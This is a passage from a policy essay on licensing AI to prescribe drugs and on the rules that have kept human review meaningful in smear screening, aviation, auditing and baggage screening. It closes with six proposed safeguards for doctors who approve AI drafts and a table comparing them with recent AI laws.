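Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced versions of the act in 2026, but neither passed, according to Nonalgorithmic. Iowa's *House Study Bill 766* followed the model closely. It would have let an 11-member board license AI providers, and it included the 90-day deadline and the two-thirds rule.

House lawmakers advanced the Iowa bill in March. Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026) reports that a lobbyist for the institute was the only person who spoke in favour. Dennis Tibben, who represents independent physicians, wanted a trained human as a safety check, especially while the models are so new. His argument supports a trial with human review more than a permanent ban, since the models won't always be new.

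The AFT, a union that represents nurses as well as teachers, thinks Montana could be the next target. In AFT's *Healthcare workers warn*, the Maryland doctor Michael Massey says that there doesn't seem to be any accountability under the act. That is not strictly true, because the company could be sued, fined or closed, but no individual who made the decision would have a licence at stake. Nonalgorithmic states the objection more precisely, saying that a doctor's licence binds a person whom a board can ask to explain a choice.

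Massey also described a patient whose dementia had progressed further than anyone had realised. During a visit, he noticed that the patient had missed several appointments and arranged closer follow-up. A chatbot might never have found out, because it depends on what the patient tells it. This is a good reason to keep humans in the care of frail patients, but a weaker reason to require one when a healthy 35-year-old wants more allergy tablets.

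The union fears that hospitals would use AI to avoid hiring staff in places that already have too few. The act gives that fear some basis. The state may limit how many patients a company has during the trial, but the limits wouldn't apply to consenting patients with a doctor's referral who live in a shortage area or have several chronic illnesses. The exception would help people who can't find a doctor, but it would also exempt some of the sickest patients from a limit meant to contain the harm if the software is unsafe.

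### Permission for a single task

The AMA has moved towards a middle position. In March 2026 some members proposed *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (AMA, 2026), which would have had the AMA draft a model law against using AI in place of a doctor to prescribe. But the governance framework it published on 13 October accepts that AI may take on clinical functions if evidence supports it. Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, reports that the framework covers, among other things, what the AI may do, in which situations, and who is accountable. The AMA then published a liability brief, which Muoio (2026), in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, describes as building on the framework.

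According to Nonalgorithmic, the framework's "licensure" is defined in a footnote as permission to work in a specified clinical capacity, "not licensure to practice medicine". Hospitals already give surgeons similarly limited permission. A state licence lets a surgeon practise medicine, but the hospital decides which operations she may perform there, based on her training and results. In November the AMA announced a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician.

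Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, develop the idea in more detail by defining five levels of autonomy, from software that only provides information to software that manages treatment and adapts it over time. Each level applies to one action in one task, so the same program could order a routine blood test by itself but need approval to change a dose. At the third level, AI prepares an action, and a human must give explicit, informed authorisation for that case before the AI can carry it out. At the fourth, AI acts within set limits without case-by-case approval. Doctronic's software would move from the third level to the fourth when doctors stopped approving renewals in advance.

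Liu and Liu propose a written "automation scope of practice" for each task, recording what the AI may do and under what conditions. If a condition fails, the permission lapses. For blood pressure tablets, the scope could let AI renew a prescription only if a potassium test from the past six months was normal. That rule would have automatically referred the man with the failing kidneys to a doctor. Liu and Liu have not tested the scheme in clinics, and they acknowledge that someone needs to check whether different people would classify the same system the same way.

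The model act also confines AI to uses for which the company has validated it, so the two approaches are closer than their supporters suggest. They differ mainly over the burden of proof. The AMA wants evidence before AI gets authority over a task, while the Cicero Institute wants evidence before the state restricts AI, although the institute also requires a company to meet benchmarks before it gets a full licence. The difference matters most for rare errors, because a small trial may provide no convincing evidence either way.

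The AMA's approach protects patients better while the evidence is thin. It also protects doctors' work, and the AMA could keep asking for more evidence indefinitely. The American College of Physicians holds that licensing should not stop qualified human clinicians from providing care that matches their demonstrated competence. To limit such delay, a legislature could apply this principle to AI by publishing in advance the results a system would need to be allowed to do a task, much as the FDA told Johnson & Johnson how Sedasys could operate without an on-site anaesthetist.

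### What federal law allows

A state can't decide alone whether AI may prescribe drugs, because federal law lets a pharmacist dispense a prescription drug only if a practitioner licensed by law has prescribed it. The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would count AI as a practitioner if the state authorised it to prescribe the drug and the FDA approved or cleared the software. Congress has not passed the bill, and a similar one from 2023 failed.

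Requiring both FDA clearance and a state licence is sensible, since the FDA has experience testing medical software and the states have experience supervising practice. The main licence in the Cicero Institute's model act is designed to work without FDA clearance, on the theory that AI care is a professional service rather than a medical device. It is unclear whether a company with such a licence would count as a practitioner under existing federal law. The FDA might also regard the software as a device whatever a state calls it, and the model act, by its own terms, can't authorise anything federal law prohibits.

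Federal law also limits the reach of the state laws on insurance denials. About two-thirds of Americans with employer health cover are in plans that the employer funds itself, and a 1974 federal statute largely exempts these plans from state insurance rules. A worker in Arizona may therefore lack the right to an individual review that the new law gives a neighbour with a different employer.

Congress could go much further and override state AI laws generally. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing many of those laws. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for a proposal for national legislation. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and Tanner reported in November 2026 that there was still no comprehensive federal framework for medical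 AI.

If Congress overrode state AI laws, older licensing statutes might survive because they apply to everyone and don't mention AI. The ban the Senate removed had an exception for such general laws. Illinois's rules on how therapists use AI would be at risk, but an ordinary statute that reserves prescribing for licensed practitioners probably would not. Arizona's law on denials might also survive, since the final version requires a doctor's individual review whatever tool the insurer uses. A state that wants its human requirement to last therefore has a reason to describe what the human must do without mentioning AI.

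### Law firms built around AI

Legal regulators have admitted AI businesses without creating a new kind of licence. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which covers England and Wales, announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that provides its services through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts in the small claims court, where claims are generally limited to £10,000. It charges £2 to write a letter demanding payment.

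The firm's solicitors remain responsible for its work, it must carry insurance like any other firm, and clients must approve each step. The system is also not allowed to propose case law, so the regulator didn't have to trust a solicitor to notice invented precedents, the best-known danger of legal AI. Most schemes for human review would be safer if they first barred the machine from tasks where its errors are hardest to catch.

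Philip Young, the lawyer who co-founded the firm, planned to check all of its output at first and later only a sample. The £2 price of a letter can't pay for much more, since it would cover less than a minute of a solicitor's time at the $3 a minute used earlier for a doctor. Sampling is reasonable for letters that demand payment of a simple invoice, and the amounts at stake are small. Unlike the Cicero Institute's medical director, Young answers to his regulator for what the firm sends out, even when he hasn't read it.

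Most American states allow only lawyers to own law firms, partly to prevent investors from interfering with a lawyer's judgement. Arizona abolished this restriction in January 2021 and had licensed more than 100 businesses with non-lawyer owners by 2025. Each must appoint a lawyer responsible for compliance, and lawyers must still do the work that the law reserves for them.

A software company can therefore own a law firm in Arizona and employ the lawyers who approve its drafts. It can invest more than most partnerships and may offer cheaper help to people who now have none. But its owners, who need no licence and so have none to lose, could press the lawyers to approve more drafts per hour. Requiring lawyers to own the firm wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since lawyers ran the firms that approved debt collection suits in seconds. Limiting each signer's workload would address the danger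 more directly than restricting who can own the firm.

### Licensing the engineers

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, the law professor Chinmayi Sharma proposes applying licensing at an earlier stage, by requiring engineers to have a licence to build commercial AI products. The profession would set technical standards for each field and discipline members who broke them. She argues that harmful AI often results from engineers who don't know how to build safer systems or whose employers tell them not to.

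Her best argument is that engineers can prevent errors that no later reviewer will catch. A doctor can't tell from one draft that the software ignores missing blood tests, but the engineer who designed it can make it stop and prompt for them. A licence would also give that engineer a reason to cite to her employer for refusing to release the product. Licensing these engineers goes further than the "AI architect" proposal, under which a few licensed specialists would approve systems that other people built.

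But a state would struggle to decide who needs the licence. Hundreds of people may contribute to one system, including those who collect the data and those who adapt a finished model for a clinic. Few of them make a decision that can be traced to a particular patient's injury. A state also can't easily license engineers in other countries. And if AI writes most of the code, the engineer becomes another person signing off on a machine's drafts. The new profession could also restrict entry and raise its members' pay, as Friedman would have predicted.

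The United States has tried a voluntary licence for software engineers. The national council that writes engineering examinations introduced one for the field in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Employers didn't ask for the licence, and the law seldom required it. Sharma's licence would be compulsory, so it wouldn't fail for lack of applicants, but the profession would first have to agree on what to test. Examiners can test bridge engineers on loads and materials whose behaviour has been understood for generations, but an examination on building safe AI might soon be out of date.

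## Rules that have kept human checks working

Whether a state licenses the doctor, the AI company or its engineers, someone still has to check the software's work while an employer pushes for speed. Laboratories, airlines and audit firms have faced this problem for decades. In all three industries, detailed rules have kept checking from becoming a pure formality, though none of the rules has worked perfectly.

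### Cervical smears and the 100-slide limit

In a cervical smear test, a laboratory worker called a screener checks a slide of cells from a woman's cervix for any that might turn into cancer. A doctor examines the slides the screener finds suspicious, but usually not the ones called negative. Most slides are normal and a missed cancer can take years to appear, so a laboratory could rush its screeners for a long time before anyone noticed.

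In 1987 Walt Bogdanich of the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that some American laboratories paid screeners by the slide and let them read far more slides than experts considered safe. A laboratory near Milwaukee later pleaded no contest to reckless homicide after misreading the smears of two women who died. Congress passed a law in 1988, and detailed federal rules followed in 1992.

The rules allow a screener to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, and fewer if she works less than eight hours. This gives her almost five minutes per slide. The limit covers all the laboratories she works in, so she can't read 100 slides during the day and another 100 elsewhere in the evening. Her supervisor must set a personal limit based on her accuracy, reassess it at least every six months, and never treat 100 as a target. The laboratory must record how many slides she examined and the hours she spent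 on them.

A qualified colleague must also re-examine at least 10% of negative slides, including some chosen at random, before the laboratory reports those results. If a woman turns out to have cancer or a serious precancerous change, the laboratory must recheck her negative smears from the previous five years.

Random rescreening catches few mistakes directly. Suppose a screener reads 2,000 slides a month, of which 100 are abnormal. A 10% sample of her negatives will contain, on average, one missed abnormal slide if she misses 10 and two if she misses 20. A month of rescreening therefore can't reliably distinguish a good screener from one who misses twice as many.

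For this reason it helps that screeners must also pass a yearly test on slides with known answers. The first attempt has ten slides, and the pass mark is 90%. Someone who keeps failing has to stop reading smears until she gets more training and passes. National testing began only in 2005, 13 years after the rule, and about 9% of people failed their first attempt that year. If a laboratory ignores the testing rules, the government can bar it from examining smears and suspend its Medicare payments for them under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012).

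Most states don't license screeners, so the rules depend mainly on what the laboratory could lose. That makes sense because the laboratory sets the pace of work. The daily slide limit also applies to its competitors, so a laboratory that gives screeners enough time can't lose business to one that makes them read 300 slides a day. Nobody has isolated the rules' effect on cervical cancer deaths, which were already falling.

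### When computers began choosing where to look

The FDA approved two systems, in 2003 and 2008, that select small areas of each slide for the screener to examine. The FDA explains that if she sees nothing abnormal in those areas and the sample is adequate, she can report the slide as negative without looking at the rest. Otherwise she must examine the whole slide.

Regulators then had to decide how much of the daily limit such a slide should use. One of the systems originally had a limit of 170 slides a day, according to Faison (2012). The FDA later told laboratories to count a slide as half if the screener examines only the selected areas, as one if she examines the whole slide by hand, and as one and a half if she does both. The daily total still can't exceed 100. If one slide in five needs both kinds of review and the rest need only the selected areas examined, the average slide counts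 as 0.7, so she can examine 142 a day.

This kept the limit meaningful. But because each full review counts as another whole slide toward the daily limit, a manager who wants more output has a reason to discourage full reviews. Hologic (2021), which makes one of the systems, warns laboratories that the daily maximum is only an upper limit.

The evidence on accuracy is mixed. In an English trial published in 2011, Henry Kitchener and colleagues found that computer assistance let screeners work 60 to 80% faster but made them about 8% less likely to detect serious precancerous changes. In 2010, Tarik Elsheikh and colleagues found that American screeners using one of the systems became significantly less accurate above 100 slides a day. A newer AI system shows the screener a gallery of cells along with the whole digital slide, and she can return to the glass slide if unsure. It improved sensitivity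 for some abnormalities in a study of 1,994 slides, according to Innolitics' *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI algorithm*.

There is still disagreement over whether to loosen or tighten the limit. Roberson (2012), speaking for a screeners' society, argued that the limit predates automation and should be more flexible. In August 2026, New York's public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center (2026), proposed a stricter limit of 80 smears a day.

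### The second pilot

Automation eliminated the radio operator, the navigator and, from the 1980s, the flight engineer from the cockpit, but airliners still need two pilots. On long flights, airlines carry extra pilots so that some can rest. By 2021, Airbus and the airline Cathay Pacific were working on a way for one pilot to fly alone at cruising altitude while the other slept, which would allow smaller crews on those routes.

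The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on flights with one pilot during the cruise and on flights with one pilot throughout. The work included a risk assessment by Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs*. EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, researchers could not sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot during the cruise is as safe as two. It reached the same conclusion about single-pilot flights, as AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports.

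The international pilots' federation told ICAO, the UN aviation body, in a paper that the dangers of leaving one pilot alone at the controls include illness, fatigue, a heavy workload and errors that nobody else notices. In February 2024, a Lufthansa co-pilot lost consciousness while the captain was in the toilet, and the aircraft flew on autopilot for about ten minutes with nobody in control. The captain got back in and landed safely. It might have taken him much longer to return if he had been asleep in a bunk.

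EASA has paused work on new rules for reduced-crew flights. It wants cockpits that can monitor a pilot's health and workload and detect security threats before it reconsiders (AVweb, *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*). It had already moved its decision from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). Unions are campaigning to keep two pilots on every flight (ITF, *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*). They have jobs to protect, as the anaesthesiologists did, but EASA's own research supports their position.

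The requirement for a second pilot has survived partly because EASA puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove it. The Cicero Institute's model act reverses that burden once a company has its licence. The second pilot also has work to do throughout the flight. While one pilot flies, the other watches the instruments, reads checklists and speaks up about deviations. A doctor who sees only finished drafts has no such continuous role. Two pilots can still fail together, as happened on Air France Flight 447.

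In September 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration ended an exemption that let certain Cessna Citation business jets fly without a second pilot. It cited safety and "widespread noncompliance" with the rules, as Godlewski (2026) reports in *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*. The exemption had lasted 40 years and covered about 1,250 aircraft, according to Comoglio (2026) in *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*. It replaced a person with a list of conditions, as do Utah's agreements with AI companies, which will need the same policing.

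### Inspecting the auditors

The PCAOB, the American audit regulator, sends inspectors to read the working papers behind a selection of audits. They ask whether the auditor had enough evidence for her opinion when she signed it, even if the accounts turned out to be right. The most serious findings go into Part I.A of a public report on the firm. The PCAOB inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years.

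The table shows the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency. The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit about 80% of the American stock market by value.

| Inspection year | All inspected firms | Big Four |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 39% | 20% |
| 2025 | 23% | 8% |

The figures up to 2024 come from Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025) and *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). The 2025 figures come from Jha's *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (2026), which puts the 2024 deficiency rate for all firms at 38%.

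The evidence for inspecting auditors is stronger than the evidence for requiring their signatures. A 2016 study by Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors whom the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, could inspect with auditors in countries that refused to let its inspectors in. The auditors open to inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls, and those clients' profits showed fewer signs of manipulation.

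The deficiency rates are hard to interpret. Ho and Flook (2026) explain in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* that inspectors choose most audits because they look risky and only some at random, so the rates don't describe a typical audit. The profession's own Center for Audit Quality adds in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that only one of 312 audits inspected in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts. That is reassuring, but an auditor who skips a test has done poor work even if the accounts turn out to be correct.

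Critics also doubt the recent improvement. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) estimates a 1 in 14,000 chance that random variation explains the Big Four's fall from 20% to 8%. It suggests that the regulator has become more lenient, since the Securities and Exchange Commission had replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. According to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*, only five of the 33 enforcement actions against auditors that the PCAOB completed in 2025 came after its chair left in July.

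The calculation rules out luck only if inspectors chose audits the same way both years. The blog's explanation is, by its own account, speculative. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Outsiders can't tell whether audits improved or inspections became gentler, because the law keeps the firms' objections to draft findings secret.

The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to concentrate on firms' quality-control systems and use individual audits to test whether those systems work. In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, he said that the current sample gives an incomplete view of a firm. A similar approach could suit clinics that use AI, as long as inspectors keep opening patients' files, because a clinic's written policy may require doctors to read every blood test even if they don't have time to.

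### Planted errors

Airport baggage screeners face much the same problem as a doctor with good software, because almost every bag is harmless. Some X-ray machines therefore occasionally add a picture of a gun or bomb to the image of a real bag. If the screener sees it, she presses a button and the machine notifies her that it was a test. It also notifies her if she misses it.

Unlike agreement rates, planted cases (drafts with deliberate errors) measure how often a reviewer catches mistakes. Suppose software makes one serious mistake in 1,000 drafts. A doctor who approves every draft unread agrees with the software 100% of the time, and 99.9% of her decisions are right. If her clinic plants an error in one of every 100 drafts and she reviews 200 a day, she will miss every planted error, about ten in a five-day week.

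The clinic can also estimate how many real errors get past a more careful doctor. If she catches 75% of planted errors and finds 15 real ones in a month, there were probably about 20 real errors, of which she missed about five. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. The estimate is also rough at first. If she catches 30 of 40 planted errors in the first month, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 86%.

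Planted cases have an advantage over the smear screeners' yearly test, because the reviewer doesn't know when she is being tested. She also sees errors more often, which helps her stay alert. But planted cases test only one step of the process. In 2015 American news media reported that undercover investigators had got mock weapons or explosives past airport security in 67 of 70 attempts, even though screeners had been seeing planted images for years. Similarly, an error planted in a draft won't reveal that the laboratory never sent the blood test results.

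### Six safeguards for AI sign-offs

These cases suggest six safeguards for a professional who approves AI drafts. The costs below use the earlier figure of $3 a minute for her time.

A workload limit stops a reviewer's employer from cutting each review to a few seconds. A limit of 240 prescription renewals in an eight-hour day would allow two minutes each and cost $6 per renewal, more than Doctronic charges its patients. The limit should depend on difficulty, as it does for smears, and cover her work for all employers combined. A clinic could get around it by labelling hard cases as simple or treating the maximum as a quota, and a limit can't make the reviewer use the time well.

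Independent sampling can show whether she does. If a second doctor checks 5% of the drafts and spends three minutes on each, the cost averages 45 cents across all drafts. The second doctor should work from the patient's records without seeing the first doctor's decision, and someone outside the clinic should choose the cases at random. Otherwise the clinic can pick easy cases or hire a lenient colleague. Even with a fair sample, the second doctor will find few rare errors, as with the smears.

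Planted errors give a faster answer. Planting one in every 100 drafts adds about 6 cents per draft in review time, plus the cost of writing the errors. The software must stop any planted draft that a doctor approves, because a fake prescription that reaches a pharmacy could kill someone. A clinic that writes its own tests can make them too easy, and doctors may warn each other about them, so an outside body should write the tests and change them often.

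The doctor also needs access to the evidence behind the draft, such as the latest potassium result. The main expense is connecting the laboratory's system to the software that displays the draft, and reading the result may take her another minute. The clinic could technically comply by putting the result on page 143 of a 200-page file, and the doctor could open the file without reading it. Requiring her to enter the potassium value herself would make it harder to skip the reading, as long as the software doesn't fill it in for her.

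Protected refusal means that an employer can't punish a doctor for declining to sign. Refusals cost money because another doctor has to see the patient, and some refusals will be overcautious. A legal right may not be enough, because a clinic could still punish a doctor quietly by not renewing her contract. Many European pilots fly while exhausted because they fear sanctions, according to a survey in *ECA sieht kaum Fortschritte beim Ermüdungsmanagement der Airlines*, and three in four reported nodding off briefly in the cockpit. Paying a doctor the same for a refusal as for an approval would remove one pressure to sign, but she could then refuse every difficult case to avoid being sued.

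Finally, the software should record how long the doctor spent on each draft, what she opened and what she changed. This costs very little, since most systems already log it. The log in Daniel Bock's case came out only because he sued, so a regulator should be able to inspect such records without a lawsuit. A doctor can fake the time by leaving a draft open, and fake an edit by moving a comma. Catching a planted error is harder to fake, so the records are much more useful when some drafts also contain planted errors.

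### What recent AI laws contain

None of the seven 2025 state laws on insurance denials, treatment and therapy contains all six safeguards, and most contain none of them explicitly. The European Union's 2024 AI Act goes further, but its rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet.

| Safeguard | Closest provision | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Workload limit | The EU act requires employers to support the people who oversee AI | A maximum number of cases |
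| Independent sampling | Texas SB 815 lets the insurance commissioner audit AI tools | A required sample of reviewed cases |
| Planted errors | None | Everything |
| Underlying evidence | Arizona HB 2175 requires individual review that doesn't rely solely on a recommendation | A list of records the doctor must open |
| Protected refusal | The EU act requires that overseers be able to disregard the AI's output | Explicit protection from dismissal |
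| Records of time and changes | The EU act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically | A record of how long each review took |

Some of the 33 health care AI bills that governors signed in 2026 may go further. Utah's agreement with Doctronic requires sampling, but it binds only one company. The Texas medical board could add a log of review times to its standard for records made with AI, without waiting for a new statute.
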